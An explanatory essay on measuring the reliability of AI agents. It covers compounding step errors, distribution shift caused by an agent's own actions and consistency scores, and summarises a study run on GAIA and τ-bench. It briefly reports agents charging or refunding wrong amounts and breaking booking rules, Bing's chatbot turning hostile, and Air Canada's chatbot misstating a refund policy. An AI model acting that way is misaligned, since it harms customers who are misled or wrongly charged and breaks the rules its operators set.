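In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text. In use, every token it generates becomes part of its next input, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became argumentative or hostile in long conversations, after which Microsoft limited their length.

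An agent also changes what it observes. If a booking agent searches for flights on the wrong Friday, all the pages it reads next will be about that date. Write xₜ for what the agent observes at step t and aₜ for what it does. Over T steps, the probability of a sequence of observations is

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · Π P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, a₁, …, xₜ, aₜ), with aₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

The product runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The model f is now part of the distribution, so replacing it changes the inputs as well as the responses. Engineers therefore can't compare two agents fairly on a recording of one agent's steps.

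Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps if its previous step was right, but in 90% if its previous step was wrong, because it doesn't recognise that it is on the wrong page. When engineers test it on steps recorded from a flawless human expert, it fails 1% of the time. When it acts alone, its long-run failure rate π satisfies

π = 0.01 · (1 − π) + 0.9 · π

which gives π = 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. The test on the expert's steps is accurate for the distribution it covers, but the agent doesn't stay in that distribution.

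Long tasks are demanding even without this effect. If each step fails independently with probability 1%, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent could fail on only about one step in 10,000.

Failures at different steps are probably not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many steps and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that one task in ten carries a 10% risk of failure at every step and the rest carry none. The average risk is still 1%, but the agent completes 90% of its tasks. If the risk is instead 1% for the first 50 steps of every task and 3% for the last 50, perhaps because the record of earlier steps becomes confusing, the agent completes only 13%. An average of one failure per 100 steps can go with any success rate from 0%, if every task contains exactly one failure, to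 99%, if all the failures occur in 1% of tasks.

Agents can also correct their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its mistakes as they occur has an effective failure rate of 0.2% per step. If the steps are independent, it completes 82% of 100-step tasks. The failure rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of success on whole tasks.

### Consistency and predictability

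*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes 12 measurements in four dimensions, all meant to be separate from the average success rate. Consistency is how much the agent's behavior stays the same when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it succeeded. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on changing bookings without permission, and how much harm those violations cause.

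Consistency of outcomes shows what a failure probability leaves out. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p̂ of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of all runs. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1, and a company could give the other tasks to its staff. The other agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.04 and would succeed five times in a row on only 8% of tasks.

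The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two tests: GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, and repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed with 20% probability.

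Over the 24 months of releases, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, even with the setting that minimises deliberate randomness. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some were sensitive to rewording.

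Recent models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, the agents' confidence did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it became worse. Newer models also broke fewer of τ-bench's rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

An agent that fails every task still gets a perfect score for consistency, and one that seldom succeeds can get a perfect score for robustness. With only five runs per task, chance also makes erratic agents look more consistent. The agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has an expected score of about 0.23, not 0.04. The conference version of the paper corrects an error in the preprint's calculation of this measure, but a small number of runs still has this effect. The study also ran the agents with only one program on each test,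 and a different program could change the results.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts this for an agent that never fails but points out that current agents are far from that. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in a tool for generating ideas. The paper lets users leave out measurements that don't suit their purpose.

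### A stated distribution of tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives three reasons for not yet applying the classical definition of reliability to agents. Failure is ambiguous, because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. Nobody can list in advance all the websites, tools and instructions that an agent will encounter. And the conditions of use, such as software, data and users' habits, keep changing.

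For a particular job, a company can resolve much of this by treating a whole task as one case. An airline could define a task as a customer's request together with the state of the booking system when it arrives. It could count the task as a failure if the refund is wrong or the agent breaks a rule along the way. It might also count any false statement about its policies, since Air Canada had to pay damages after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. With D for the distribution of such tasks,

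reliability = 1 − P(the agent fails on a task drawn from D)

The failure probability also covers any randomness in the agent and its tools. The agent's actions affect what it observes during a task but have little effect on what the next customer requests, so D is nearly independent of the model. The usual test calculations then apply, and 300 randomly drawn tasks without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is at most 1%. Running 60 tasks five times each does not support the same claim, because it covers only 60 different requests. Passing all 26 tasks from τ-bench would support a limit of only about 11%.

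This definition replaces the training distribution with the distribution of tasks the model is used for. It therefore no longer separates reliability from robustness in the narrow sense, a distinction that helps developers decide what to fix. Developers can recover some of that distinction by tracing failures to particular parts of the training data, as with Tülu 3's denials, but only if they have access to the data.

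A single failure probability also leaves out information that a company may need. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of requests, and staff can detect every failure before it does harm. Retrying those requests once reduces the failure rate to 1% if failures occur at random, but achieves nothing if the agent always fails on the same requests. Measuring the agent's consistency across repeated attempts distinguishes these cases, and a useful confidence score could identify some of the failures before staff check them.

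Measuring consistency and predictability still requires a distribution of tasks. The scores are averages over the tasks in a test, and the same models improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* predicts that researchers will eventually formalise failures, operating conditions and the distribution of demands. Its main disagreement with advocates of a formal definition is over whether to wait for one before measuring.

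The better starting point for measuring reliability depends on the job. An airline has records of past refund requests and written rules for handling them, so it can already state its distribution of tasks and measure consistency and predictability alongside the failure probability. The developer of a general assistant has no comparable list of the requests people will make. Scores on several named tests are then more defensible than a single reliability figure, because a buyer can at least check whether any of the tests resembles the intended use.
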